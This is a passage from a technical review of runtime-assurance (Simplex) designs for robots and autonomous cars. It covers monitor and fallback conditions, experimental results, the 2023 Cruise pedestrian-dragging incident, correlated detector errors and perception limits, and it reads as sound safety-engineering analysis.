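A robot that never leaves its fallback gets little benefit from a better planner. Desai and colleagues point out that most earlier designs specified only the switch to the fallback. Their programming framework, SOTER, also specifies the return. The programmer defines a safe region, a smaller inner region and a time Δ between checks. A module is well-formed if it meets these conditions:

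1. Timing: both controllers run at least once in every period Δ, and they control the same outputs.
2. Safety: from any state in the safe region, the fallback keeps the robot in that region for ever.
3. Recovery: from any state in the safe region, the fallback brings the robot into the inner region within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
4. Return: from any state in the inner region, the robot stays in the safe region for at least 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

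The monitor takes control from the unverified component when some sequence of commands could move the robot out of the safe region within two periods (2Δ). It gives control back when the robot is in the inner region. The window is two periods long because one may pass before the next check and another before the fallback runs. For the corridor robot, using this window would raise the threshold from 1.70 m to 2.03 m, unless the 0.3 s reaction time already includes the wait for the fallback to run.

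Desai and colleagues prove that if a well-formed module starts in its safe region with the fallback in charge, it never leaves that region. The proof assumes nothing about the unverified controller except the set of commands it can send.

A fallback that only brakes does not meet the recovery condition. If it takes over at the edge of the corridor robot's recoverable set, the robot stops with no space left ahead. The planner is allowed to control a stationary robot only if about 10 cm ahead is clear, because the robot could reach 0.2 m/s in 0.2 s. The robot would be safe but stuck. If the fallback could also back up by 10 cm, the planner could take over again, but someone would have to prove that reversing is safe. The safety proof does not use the recovery condition, so a robot can satisfy the theorem and still never finish its delivery.

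The regions can also be ranges of battery charge. Desai and colleagues built a drone with a separate module for its battery, and that module's fallback lands the drone. The monitor calculates the most charge that any command could use in 2Δ. If the charge left after that might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the fallback takes over. The normal flight plan resumes only when the battery is more than 85% charged.

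The drone's unverified flight controller was fast but sometimes overshot a turn and hit an obstacle. Another module protected the drone by switching between this controller and a slower fallback. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the unverified controller alone, 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the module.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, or about 1,500 km. The unverified controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough. This violated the timing condition, so the theorem did not apply. If the 109 interventions do not include the crashes, the fallback was too late in about a quarter of the emergencies.

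Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which runs each task by a fixed deadline, would prevent these crashes. Their setting was also easier than most because the obstacles were stationary and known in advance, there was no wind, and they trusted the drone's estimate of its own position.

### Making sure the fallback runs on time

Nesti and colleagues address the timing problem with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs on one machine, and the fallback, the monitor and the software for the motors run on a second, so the network cannot use up their processor time or memory. For the pendulum, the second machine had a real-time operating system. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's answer was late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest answer took 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms control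 period.

The other test used a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini rover in a corridor about two metres wide. A neural network steered the rover using a laser scanner, and the monitor checked the distances every 100 ms. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. After a stop, a human operator had to approve the restart.

Nesti and colleagues set these distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. To test the distances, they drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. It also stopped when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it. When they doubled the network's speed commands to simulate a cyberattack, the fallback limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

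These tests show that the design can work on a real robot, but the rover has no proof like the corridor robot's. On a more slippery floor, the same distances might be too short. Both of the rover's virtual machines also ran Linux rather than a real-time operating system, so the evidence that its fallback runs on time comes only from measurements.

### What did Safe-ROS verify?

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used the same type of rover for a simulated inspection of a nuclear waste store. The rover ran on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of tools for connecting robot software. Standard navigation software drove the rover, and a separate program had to stop it if an obstacle came within 5 cm. A small override program passed on the navigation commands, or replaced them with a speed of zero if it received a stop signal.

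A model checker, which explores every possible execution of a program, confirmed that whenever the stopping program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the rover has stopped. Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, proved that a model of the override program sends a speed of zero after a stop request and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. The override program on the rover is written in Python, so this proof covers its logic but not the code that runs.

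The requirement was to stop immediately, but the proved property uses "eventually" because the model checker could not represent time limits. As soon as the stopping program sends the command, it also adds the belief that the rover has stopped, without waiting for the wheels to stop, so the proof would still hold if the brakes failed.

The proof would also hold if the rover were going too fast for a 5 cm limit to help, because it does not include a speed. With the corridor robot's brakes and reaction time, a robot can stop within 5 cm only at 14 cm/s or less. Engineers would therefore need a calculation like the one for the corridor robot to choose the distance.

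Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels around in the laboratory while the rover was driving, and it stopped every time one came too close. They acknowledge that their verification does not cover errors in perception, delayed messages or uncertainty in the motors. It also does not establish that the whole system is safe, or that stopping is safe, since the rover might stop next to a hazard. The navigation and safety software shared a laser scanner and a computer in the prototype, although the design allows each to have its own.

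They also say a hardware cut-off could do what the current program does. They chose software because they want later versions to do more than stop the rover, such as guiding it back to a door. That would be more useful than stopping it in a radioactive room, but it needs a map and a position estimate, so the proof would depend on more assumptions.

### Should the robot switch controllers or correct each command?

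A safety filter based on a barrier function corrects each command instead of replacing the controller. Suppose the corridor robot's planner is steering around a parked bed when the monitor triggers. A fallback that brakes in a straight line would discard that steering, and the robot would stop in front of the bed. A filter can keep the steering and reduce only the speed. Using the same stopping formula, it could let the robot continue at up to 1.23 m/s with 1 m of clear space, so the robot loses less time.

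Jäger and colleagues compare the two approaches and prefer switching for robots with small computers. For some robots, nobody can guarantee that a filter will finish its calculation within each control cycle. Proving that a filter is safe is also harder, because a valid barrier function can be difficult to find. A Simplex design only requires finding some of the states from which one simple controller can recover. If many recoverable states are left out, the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary, but the robot is still safe.

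It is less clear which approach gives smoother motion. A switch can cause a jolt when the fallback takes over. A filter makes smaller corrections, but near the boundary, sensor noise can turn them on and off many times a second, which wears out the motors. Switching can have the same problem if the monitor takes and returns control at the same threshold. For this reason, Nesti and colleagues let the network control the pendulum until an instability score reached 1, but gave control back to the network only when the score fell below 0.1.

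The robot can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This avoids a sudden switch, but the average of two safe commands may not be safe. If the planner steers left around a bed and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into the bed.

Jäger and colleagues drew this comparison from earlier publications rather than testing all the methods on one robot, and they use it to argue for their own design. SOTER's drone took 14 seconds instead of 10, which gives some idea of how much performance is lost through switching. A filter might have slowed the drone less, but Desai and colleagues did not test one.

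### Choosing among several fallbacks

A slower fallback may recover from further away, while a faster one finishes sooner. Jäger and colleagues let the monitor choose between them. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path, as it might have to on a pavement. It had two versions of the same path-following controller, one designed for 1 m/s and one for 1.5 m/s.

Every 50 ms, the monitor predicts where the proposed command will take the robot. It allows the command if at least one of the two fallback controllers could recover from there. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback that most recently passed this check. During the recovery, it can change to the faster fallback once the robot is in that controller's recoverable set.

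Jäger and colleagues calculated each recoverable set in advance, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. The robot's state had only two variables, its distance from the path and its heading. While the robot was driving, each check by the monitor took 0.03 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms.

They then simulated a fault that reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds, with 1,000 runs for each design:

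| Fallbacks available | Average deviation when the monitor stepped in | Average recovery time | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| slower only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s | 0.98 m |
| faster only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s | 0.96 m |
| both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s | 0.97 m |

The robot stayed within 1 m in every run. Using both fallbacks instead of only the slower one meant the unverified controller could drift about 3 cm further on average before the monitor intervened. This is a small gain, given that the second fallback requires another controller and another set of calculations.

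The real robot did much worse with the same 50 ms prediction. The model assumed that the robot could change its speed and turning rate instantly, but its wheels slipped and its motors took time to respond. By the time the monitor stepped in, the fallback could no longer keep the robot within the limit. Jäger and colleagues repeated the fault on three circular tracks and made the monitor look further ahead:

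| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, slower fallback | Largest deviation, faster fallback | Largest deviation, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 m, but the two together failed in 3 of 43 interventions. The failures occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. This may be because the second fallback let the robot use some of the margin that had been compensating for the model error.

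With a look-ahead of 0.75 s, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions across the three designs. At 95% confidence, this result is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 4%. The look-ahead came from trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delay when calculating the recoverable sets, so that the proof would cover the margin.

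In a Simplex design, the fallback needs an accurate model, even though the unverified controller does not. If the corridor robot's brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s² on spilled oil, the monitor still switches to the fallback at 1.70 m, which is too late to avoid hitting the obstacle.

### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A monitor protects only the property it checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars with faulty planners that made them skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste too much fuel to finish. In 108 runs, a Simplex monitor that guarded only against unsafe driving detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, they completed 73%.

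The proof that the fallback is safe also covers only the situations that the model can represent. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because a fallback such as stopping or pulling over sounds safe in any situation.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi then stopped, but pulled over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

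Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the crash. But it classified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Exponent identified three errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

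Exponent's analysis is part of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients include Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman's (2024) academic analysis draws on the same report, so it does not independently confirm the technical findings. However, the findings reflect badly on Cruise's software, so there is little reason to think that the investigators softened them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

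Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The taxi had already stopped, but its software had lost track of the woman and so did not rule out pulling over, which injured her further. More fallbacks would not have helped by themselves. The taxi could already have stayed where it was, but it chose between staying and pulling over using the same mistaken account of the collision.

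The corridor robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose the hospital doesn't want it to block beds, so after any bump its fallback moves it to the nearest wall. The robot bumps into a drip stand, and the patient's tube catches on the robot's frame. Its occupancy grid can show the stand but not that a tube connects the robot to a patient. The route to the wall is clear on the grid, so the fallback passes its safety check, and the robot pulls on the tube as it moves.

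Staying still would be safer for this patient, but a robot that always stays where it stops might block a fire exit. The hospital has to decide which fallback is safe in each situation, and how the robot will tell which situation it is in. After a collision, the robot's model may be wrong in ways the robot cannot detect, so the hospital could require it to stay still until a porter has checked it, much as Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for an operator. This would block part of the corridor for a few minutes, but the porter could see the tube and free it before the robot moved.

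## When does safety stop depending on the unverified component?

A hospital that buys a learned planner for its corridor robot will probably update the planner several times a year. A Simplex design is meant to allow these updates without a new safety proof, because the proof covers the monitor and the fallback but not the planner. In the draft preprint *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which this works and show that a common way of checking a planner's proposals breaks it.

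### Why checking each proposal is not enough

Suppose beds and trolleys block the corridor, and every route that the planner can propose is unsafe. The monitor tests each route separately using noisy sensor readings, and wrongly approves an unsafe route 5% of the time. Whenever it rejects a route, the planner proposes another. If the monitor's errors on different routes are independent, the probability that it approves at least one of k unsafe routes is

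1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

That is 40% for 10 routes and 92% for 50. Many learned planners have the same effect without being adversarial, because they generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes the check.

The errors may not be independent. If they never occur together, the probability of at least one error is 5% times the number of routes tested, so it reaches 50% after 10 routes and 100% after 20. If one bad reading affects every test in the same way, the probability stays at 5%. The hospital therefore can't work out how often the robot will carry out an unsafe route from the error rate for single routes alone.

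The monitor could use a stricter test. With 10 routes, an error rate of 0.5% per route keeps the total error rate at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But a stricter test also rejects more safe routes. This correction also requires a limit on the number of proposals, and a planner that can choose any speed and steering angle has infinitely many possible proposals.

### Approving a whole set of actions

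Wan and colleagues instead have the monitor calculate a set of approved actions without relying on the planner's proposals. An action is viable if it keeps the robot safe and leaves it in a state from which the fallback can take over. If the set contains even one action that isn't viable, the monitor has made an error, which they call setwise failure.

Suppose the corridor robot's scanner shows that the nearest obstacle is between 1.9 and 2.1 m away. The monitor uses 1.9 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 1.2 m/s², it approves every speed up to 1.80 m/s, ignoring the distance covered before the next check. If the obstacle is at least 1.9 m away, the monitor will not approve an unsafe speed, however many speeds the planner proposes. If the obstacle is only 1.7 m away, some approved speeds are unsafe, but the probability of such a scanner error depends on the scanner and not on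 the number of proposals.

In general, the monitor keeps a set C of all the states the robot might be in, and approves only actions that are viable in every one. The set has to contain the true value of every quantity at the same time. If a robot estimates 13 quantities with a 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

The first half of Wan and colleagues' theorem concerns a single decision. Across all possible planners, the highest probability that the robot carries out a nonviable proposal is exactly the probability of setwise failure. The proof has two steps:

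1. The robot carries out a proposal only if it is in the approved set. If that proposal isn't viable, the set contained a nonviable action. The probability therefore can't be higher than that of setwise failure.
2. Imagine a planner that knows the robot's true state and the approved set. Whenever the set contains a nonviable action, this planner proposes it. For this planner, the two probabilities are equal.

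A guarantee that covers every planner must also cover a hypothetical one that knows the true state, even though no real planner does. With such a guarantee, the hospital can install a new version of the planner without finding out how it chooses its proposals.

### What else does the guarantee need?

To extend the result from one decision to a whole trip, Wan and colleagues add two main conditions. Under the first, a no-bypass rule, the robot carries out a proposal only if it is in the approved set, and otherwise uses the fallback. The planner must have no other way to command the motors, such as a maintenance connection left enabled by mistake. The second condition is that the approved set must not depend on unverified information from the planner.

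A monitor might save time by skipping its check when the planner reports high confidence. If a retrained planner always reports high confidence, the monitor never runs its check. But information from the planner is harmless if it can only remove actions from the approved set. The monitor could approve only actions that are both in its own set and on a list supplied by the planner.

The other condition is a certificate for the fallback, a design-time proof that the robot stays safe as long as it carries out only viable proposals and the fallback takes over from states it can handle. This proof may fail with a small probability, at most η, but that limit has to hold whichever planner is in use. If there is a 1% chance of an oil spill during a shift and the proof doesn't cover oil, η for the shift is at least 1%.

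Under these conditions, if the probability of setwise failure at decision t is at most a(t),

probability of a safety violation during T decisions ≤ a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T) + η.

If the certificate holds and no approved set contains a nonviable action, every step of the trip is safe. The probability that the certificate fails or some approved set contains a nonviable action is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures. This sum doesn't depend on the planner, so the hospital could replace the planner in the middle of a trip without changing the limit on the risk. With a poor planner, the fallback takes over more often and the medicines arrive late.

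However, the limits a(t) have to hold for every planner, and limits measured with only one planner may not. People react to how the robot drives, so a new planner may lead to different errors than the old one did. Wan and colleagues warn that conformal margins calibrated on one planner's trips do not, by themselves, cover its replacement. A hard limit on sensor error avoids this problem if it holds wherever the robot goes.

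The paper is purely mathematical and covers a robot with one monitor between the planner and the motors. A robot with separate monitors for its wheels and its arm would need a new analysis.

### How do small risks add up?

Suppose the probability of setwise failure is at most one in a million per decision, and the corridor robot's monitor makes 10 decisions a second. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the limit for the hour is

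36,000 / 1,000,000 = 3.6%,

plus η. After about 28 hours the sum passes 100%, and the limit gives no information.

The 3.6%, or 1 hour in 28, is an upper limit on the share of hours that include a collision. A faulty set does harm only if the planner proposes one of the nonviable actions in it, and even then the robot may avoid a collision, for example because the obstacle moves away. Failures may also come in runs. If a dirty scanner always causes 100 faulty sets in a row, then at the same average rate only about 1 hour in 2,800 contains a faulty set.

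But the limit holds only if the one-in-a-million figure is right. To support that figure by ranking past errors, as in conformal prediction, the hospital would need at least 999,999 past errors. Limiting the risk over an eight-hour shift to 1% would require an even smaller figure, about one in 29 million per decision.

Checking less often reduces the number of decisions. With a check every 0.5 s, the same error rate gives a limit of 0.72% an hour. But as the previous section showed, the monitor would then have to step in much further from an obstacle.

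Wan and colleagues offer a better way to calculate the limit for a shift. Engineers can require a set of possible states that contains the true state throughout the shift with probability at least 1 − Γ. If the monitor then calculates the approved actions exactly, without random sampling, the limit is Γ + η, however many decisions the shift includes. This set must be wider than one valid only at a single moment, so the robot drives more cautiously. The statistical methods for building such sets also need extra assumptions when the state changes over time, as a moving robot's does.

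### When may the safety layer use a learned output?

A monitor that ignores all learned information can be very cautious. For example, if it doesn't know which lane a car is in, it may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies when a safety layer can use learned information without losing its guarantee. Its first author is not the Bansal of the reachability tutorial.

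Synergistic Simplex builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. In the earlier design, a conventional program searches the laser scanner's data for obstacles that the learned detector has missed, and stops the car if it finds a dangerous one. Synergistic Simplex also gives this program the lane boundaries found by a neural network.

Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph. Each function is a point, and an arrow leads from it to every function that depends on its output. A fault can travel along each arrow with some probability. Whether the safety layer may use a learned function depends on that function's position relative to the learned obstacle detector:

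- Independent: no chain of arrows connects the function and the detector in either direction. They treat lane detection as independent and allow the safety layer to use it.
- Upstream: the detector depends on the function, which might be a program that cleans up the sensor data. They forbid this use, because one fault could disable both the detector and the safety layer that is supposed to catch its mistakes.
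- Downstream: the function depends on the detector, as a program that refines obstacle positions would. They exclude this case because it would create a loop, which their analysis does not cover. It could also carry the detector's mistakes into the safety layer.

For an independent function, they prove that the safety layer still prevents harm when only the obstacle detector fails. This leaves the case in which lane detection fails as well. Suppose a lane error makes the car's plan dangerous 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error makes the safety layer overlook an obstacle 50% of the time. Their formulas then give:

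| Design | Chance of a dangerous plan when both detectors fail |
|---|---|
| no safety layer | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 50.5% |

The formula doesn't guarantee that the extra risk is small, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If a lane error always misled the safety layer, Synergistic Simplex would do no better than a system without one.

They reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, since the car could drift into oncoming traffic anyway. They compare this reliance on lane detection to every Simplex design's reliance on the brakes. But a lane error doesn't always make a car drift into traffic, and if there is an obstacle ahead, Perception Simplex can still stop for it. Brakes are also much easier to test than a neural network.

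Learned information is harmless under Wan and colleagues' rule when it only removes actions from the approved set. Lane information adds actions to that set, because it lets the car keep driving when it would otherwise have to brake. The designers would therefore have to repeat the safety argument if they replaced the lane detector, but not if they replaced the obstacle detector.

### How did Synergistic Simplex drive?

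Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads without traffic in clear daylight. The unverified part was TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design 10 times in each of two situations.

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, TransFuser++ alone hit it in every run. Both safety layers prevented every collision, but no car finished its route, because each run ended once the car stopped.

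The second obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. Perception Simplex braked for it, while Synergistic Simplex usually just released the throttle:

| Design | Collisions | Routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information clearly made the safety layer less cautious. But Bansal and colleagues assumed that the lane boundaries were correct in every run, so the tests don't cover the new risk that the boundaries are wrong. They also assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors.

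The design has a second link, from the safety layer to the planner. If the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the planner information about the obstacle and allows one more try before using the fallback. This retry doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action. If the check wrongly approved 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one of two unsafe actions would be almost 10%.

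TransFuser++ could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car finished 29 of 39 routes, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The team has not yet tested both links together in one car.

### Does the graph really have no loops?

The rules for independent and upstream functions assume that information flows in one direction, from the sensors to the controls. Real driving software also sends information back. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes two such loops in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Both return the car's position, heading and speed, one to the perception software and the other directly to the controller.

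Bansal and colleagues' model covers a single processing cycle, in which information can flow in one direction even in a system like Autoware. To cover a longer drive, one can draw a copy of the graph for each cycle. The lane detector's output affects the steering, the steering affects the car's position in the next cycle, and that position affects what the obstacle detector sees, so a chain of arrows leads from the lane detector to the later obstacle detector. If each of these arrows can carry a fault, the lane detector is upstream, and the safety layer may not use it.

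This chain is harmless if the obstacle detector works equally well from every position. But if the corridor robot misjudges the edge of its path and pulls in behind a parked bed that hides a wheelchair from its camera, the path error has caused an obstacle error. Software that keeps data between cycles can link the two errors more directly. If a tracking program deletes every obstacle that appears to be outside the robot's path, one wrong path estimate can remove a real obstacle from the next cycle's list.

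### Hidden links between components

Two functions can also fail together because they share a sensor, a computer or training data. Bansal and colleagues' definition of independence allows this, since it rules out only a chain of arrows from one function to the other.

TransFuser++, for example, has one shared encoder that is first trained to detect vehicles, estimate depth and label the road, including lane markings (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*). A fault in this encoder could therefore corrupt both the lane and obstacle outputs. The upstream rule forbids the safety layer from using the encoder directly, but the same fault can still reach the safety layer through the lane output.

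The shared encoder also makes it harder to replace one part at a time. Retraining it to detect obstacles better may change the lanes it finds. The designers could freeze the encoder to prevent this, but the car may then drive worse. When they froze it during the second stage of training, the driving score fell from 54 to 44 out of 100.

Shared hardware can also make a fallback fail. In Desai and colleagues' drone simulation, the drone's computer ran the fallback too late. In Synergistic Simplex, the learned driver and the safety layer both use laser data, so mud on a shared scanner could hide an obstacle from both. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the proof assumes that no sensor fails.

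How much a second detector helps depends on how often the two fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a simple formula for two detectors that each fail with a small probability p:

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p².

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the formula gives:

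| Correlation | Obstacles that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a joint failure 11 times as likely as it would be with independent detectors.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of neural networks that classified small images. When the two networks had separate training data instead of the same data, the correlation fell from 0.71 to about 0.58 for handwritten letters and from about 0.74 to about 0.65 for photographs of animals and machines. Giving the networks different structures made almost no difference. Training them to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate.

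They also imitated different sensors by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more, but the networks were still not independent. A laser scanner and a camera differ much more than two views of a digit, so their failures may be less correlated, though these experiments can't show by how much.

Large language models, which some robots use for planning, also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of this may come from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. If a hospital uses one language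 model to check another's plans, upgrading both could therefore make their remaining mistakes overlap more.

Testing can't easily settle whether two detectors are independent enough. Suppose the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that both detectors miss the same obstacle at most once in a million trials. If it knew they were independent, each would need to pass about 3,700 trials without a failure. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, so testing the detectors separately doesn't reduce the data needed.

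The hospital can avoid relying on independence if learned outputs can only make the robot more cautious. Suppose the corridor robot's scanner already supports a safety guarantee, and the hospital adds a camera with a learned detector. The monitor adds obstacles the detector reports to its map but never removes one that the scanner has found. If the detector reports a drip stand that isn't there, the robot slows down unnecessarily. If it misses a real one, the robot still has the scanner's guarantee. The hospital can therefore retrain the detector without repeating the proof.

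## What if the safety module cannot see what it needs to know?

The corridor robot's laser scanner measures distances in one horizontal plane, 20 cm above the floor. Its readings are the same above an open stairwell as above solid floor, so no software can tell the two apart from these readings alone. A safety module that relies on them must either let the robot drive down the stairs or stop it on every stretch of solid floor that produces the same readings.

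More often, two situations look similar rather than identical, so the safety module has only weak evidence about which one the robot is in. Wan and colleagues' separation theorem showed when a guarantee survives a new planner. Their second theorem addresses how much a safety module can achieve with such evidence.

### A limit for every safety module

The theorem compares two situations, such as floor and stairwell, and an action that is safe only in the first, such as driving ahead. It uses three quantities:

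- Risk (α) is the probability that the module approves an unsafe action at the stairwell.
- Lost usefulness (β) is the probability that the module does not approve driving ahead on the floor.
- Distinguishability (δ) is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both, and 1 if no reading can occur in both.

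For every possible module,

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts at the stairwell, where the module approves driving ahead with probability at most α. Moving from the stairwell to the floor changes the probability of any set of readings by at most δ, so it changes the probability of approval by at most δ. The probability of approval on the floor, 1 − β, is therefore at most α + δ, which gives the inequality.

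If the hospital tolerates a risk of 0.01 and δ is 0.1, then β is at least 0.89, so the robot can cross solid floor at most 11% of the time. To cross it 90% of the time at the same risk, the robot needs sensors that raise δ to at least 0.89.

The 11% is a best case. The robot reaches it exactly if its floor sensor reports "floor" in 11% of readings over solid floor and 1% of readings over a stairwell, and the robot crosses only when it gets that report. A different sensor might report "drop" at 10% of stairwells and never over solid floor. Its δ is also 0.1, but the other 90% of stairwells produce the same reading as solid floor. To keep the risk at 1%, the robot would have to refuse almost every time it got that reading, so it could cross solid floor only about 1.1% of the time.

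Repeated readings help only if each one provides some information. Suppose the average light reflected from below differs by 0.02 standard deviations between the two places, and the noise is independent and normally distributed. Wan and colleagues' formula then limits δ to 0.01 × √T after T readings, or 0.1 after 100 readings. Reaching 0.89 takes at least 7,921 readings, or 13 minutes at 10 readings a second. If the average reflection is the same in both places, waiting does not help.

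The risk in the theorem covers only the trips when the stairwell is open. If that happens on 1 trip in 10,000, a module that always approves driving ahead has an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even though it fails every time it is needed. An operator might accept that rate, but it would be the same without the module.

A robot can still operate safely without telling the two situations apart. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to do so:

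- Rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by putting a gate across the stairs.
- Approve only actions that are safe in both situations, such as reversing along the route the robot has just driven.
- Hand control to the fallback, which stops the robot until a porter arrives.

They credit the case δ = 0 to earlier research on control systems that observe only some events. They add the trade-off for partial evidence.

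### When is an obstacle certain to be detected?

The hospital can't put a gate in front of every box left in the corridor, so the robot has to recognise a box while it still has room to stop. Designers can calculate the distance within which a sensor is certain to tell an obstacle from the floor, then limit the robot's speed so that it can stop within that distance. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) did this for a car, and *Synergistic Simplex* later extended the design.

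The car's laser scanner has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. A conventional program called Depth Clustering processes one column of points from this stack at a time, starting with the lowest point, which must lie on the ground. It calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next, which is zero on flat ground. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the program labels the higher point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

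For an upright obstacle on flat ground, and without sensor noise, Bansal and colleagues prove that the program detects the obstacle exactly when one of these conditions holds:

1. At least two lasers hit it.
2. One laser hits it, and the line from the last ground point to that point rises by more than 10°.

The first condition is enough because the line between two points on a vertical surface has a slope of 90°. If the line from the ground to the first of these points has slope s, the slope changes first by s and then by 90° − s, so at least one of these changes is 45° or more.

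Suppose the hospital gives the corridor robot a scanner of this kind, 50 cm above the floor, with lasers pointing 1°, 3°, 5° and so on below the horizontal. A box 12 cm high and 30 cm deep is on the floor. From 2 m away, two lasers hit the box, at heights of 3.8 and 11.1 cm, so the program detects it. From 4 m away, only one laser hits the box, 0.9 cm above the floor, and the next laser up passes over it. The next laser down hits the floor 84 cm closer to the robot. The line between those two points rises at only 0.6°, so the program mistakes the box for floor.

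By the same geometry, this scanner detects 12 cm boxes at every distance up to 2.3 m. If the robot brakes at 1.2 m/s² or more, it can travel at 2 m/s, because it needs 2.27 m to stop. For a 10 cm box, detection is certain only up to about 2 m. The speed limit follows from setting the stopping distance equal to the detection distance D:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking and L is the delay before it starts. With a 0.3 s delay, the limit for 10 cm boxes is 1.86 m/s. Somebody therefore has to decide the height of the lowest obstacle that the guarantee should cover. Bansal and colleagues assume that a road safety rule will set this height for cars.

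In the driving simulator, the obstacle was 0.75 m high, the car braked at 7.5 m/s² and the delay was 0.01 s, which gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. That limit corresponds to guaranteed detection within only about 21 m, although the scanner's range was 100 m. The 0.01 s delay was optimistic, because in the slowest measured runs the detector took 0.038 s and the checks on its output took another 0.010 s. Including both lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s, and waiting for the next scan would lower it further.

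Weather matters much more. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a laser scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated car's scanner would reach 10 m in haze, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s, and 1 m in dense fog, which would lower it to about 3.6 m/s. The car would also need a reliable way to measure visibility.

The guarantee has other conditions:

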